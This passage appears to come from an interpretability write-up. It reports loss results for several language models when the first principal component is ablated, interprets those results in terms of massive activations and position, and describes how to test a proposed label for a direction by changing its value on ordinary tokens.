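| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

The average over all tokens erases the massive activation, so the damage in that column shows only that the model depends on it somewhere. In GPT-2 and Llama, the average for the same position restores the original loss, so these models make little use of anything in PC1 beyond position. In Pythia and Qwen, much of the damage remains. PC1 may carry information about the text in these models, or the massive activations may occur at different positions in different texts. Repeating the test with separate averages for sink tokens and ordinary tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

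To test a proposed label, the analyst should also change the direction's value on ordinary tokens, by amounts that occur in real text. The model probably uses the direction as the label describes if related predictions change as the label implies, and more than they do along random directions, while unrelated predictions barely change. If predictions get worse on every subject, the direction may serve a general function, or the change may have been too large. If predictions don't change, the label may still correctly describe when the direction is active, but either later layers don't use the direction or other directions carry the same information.
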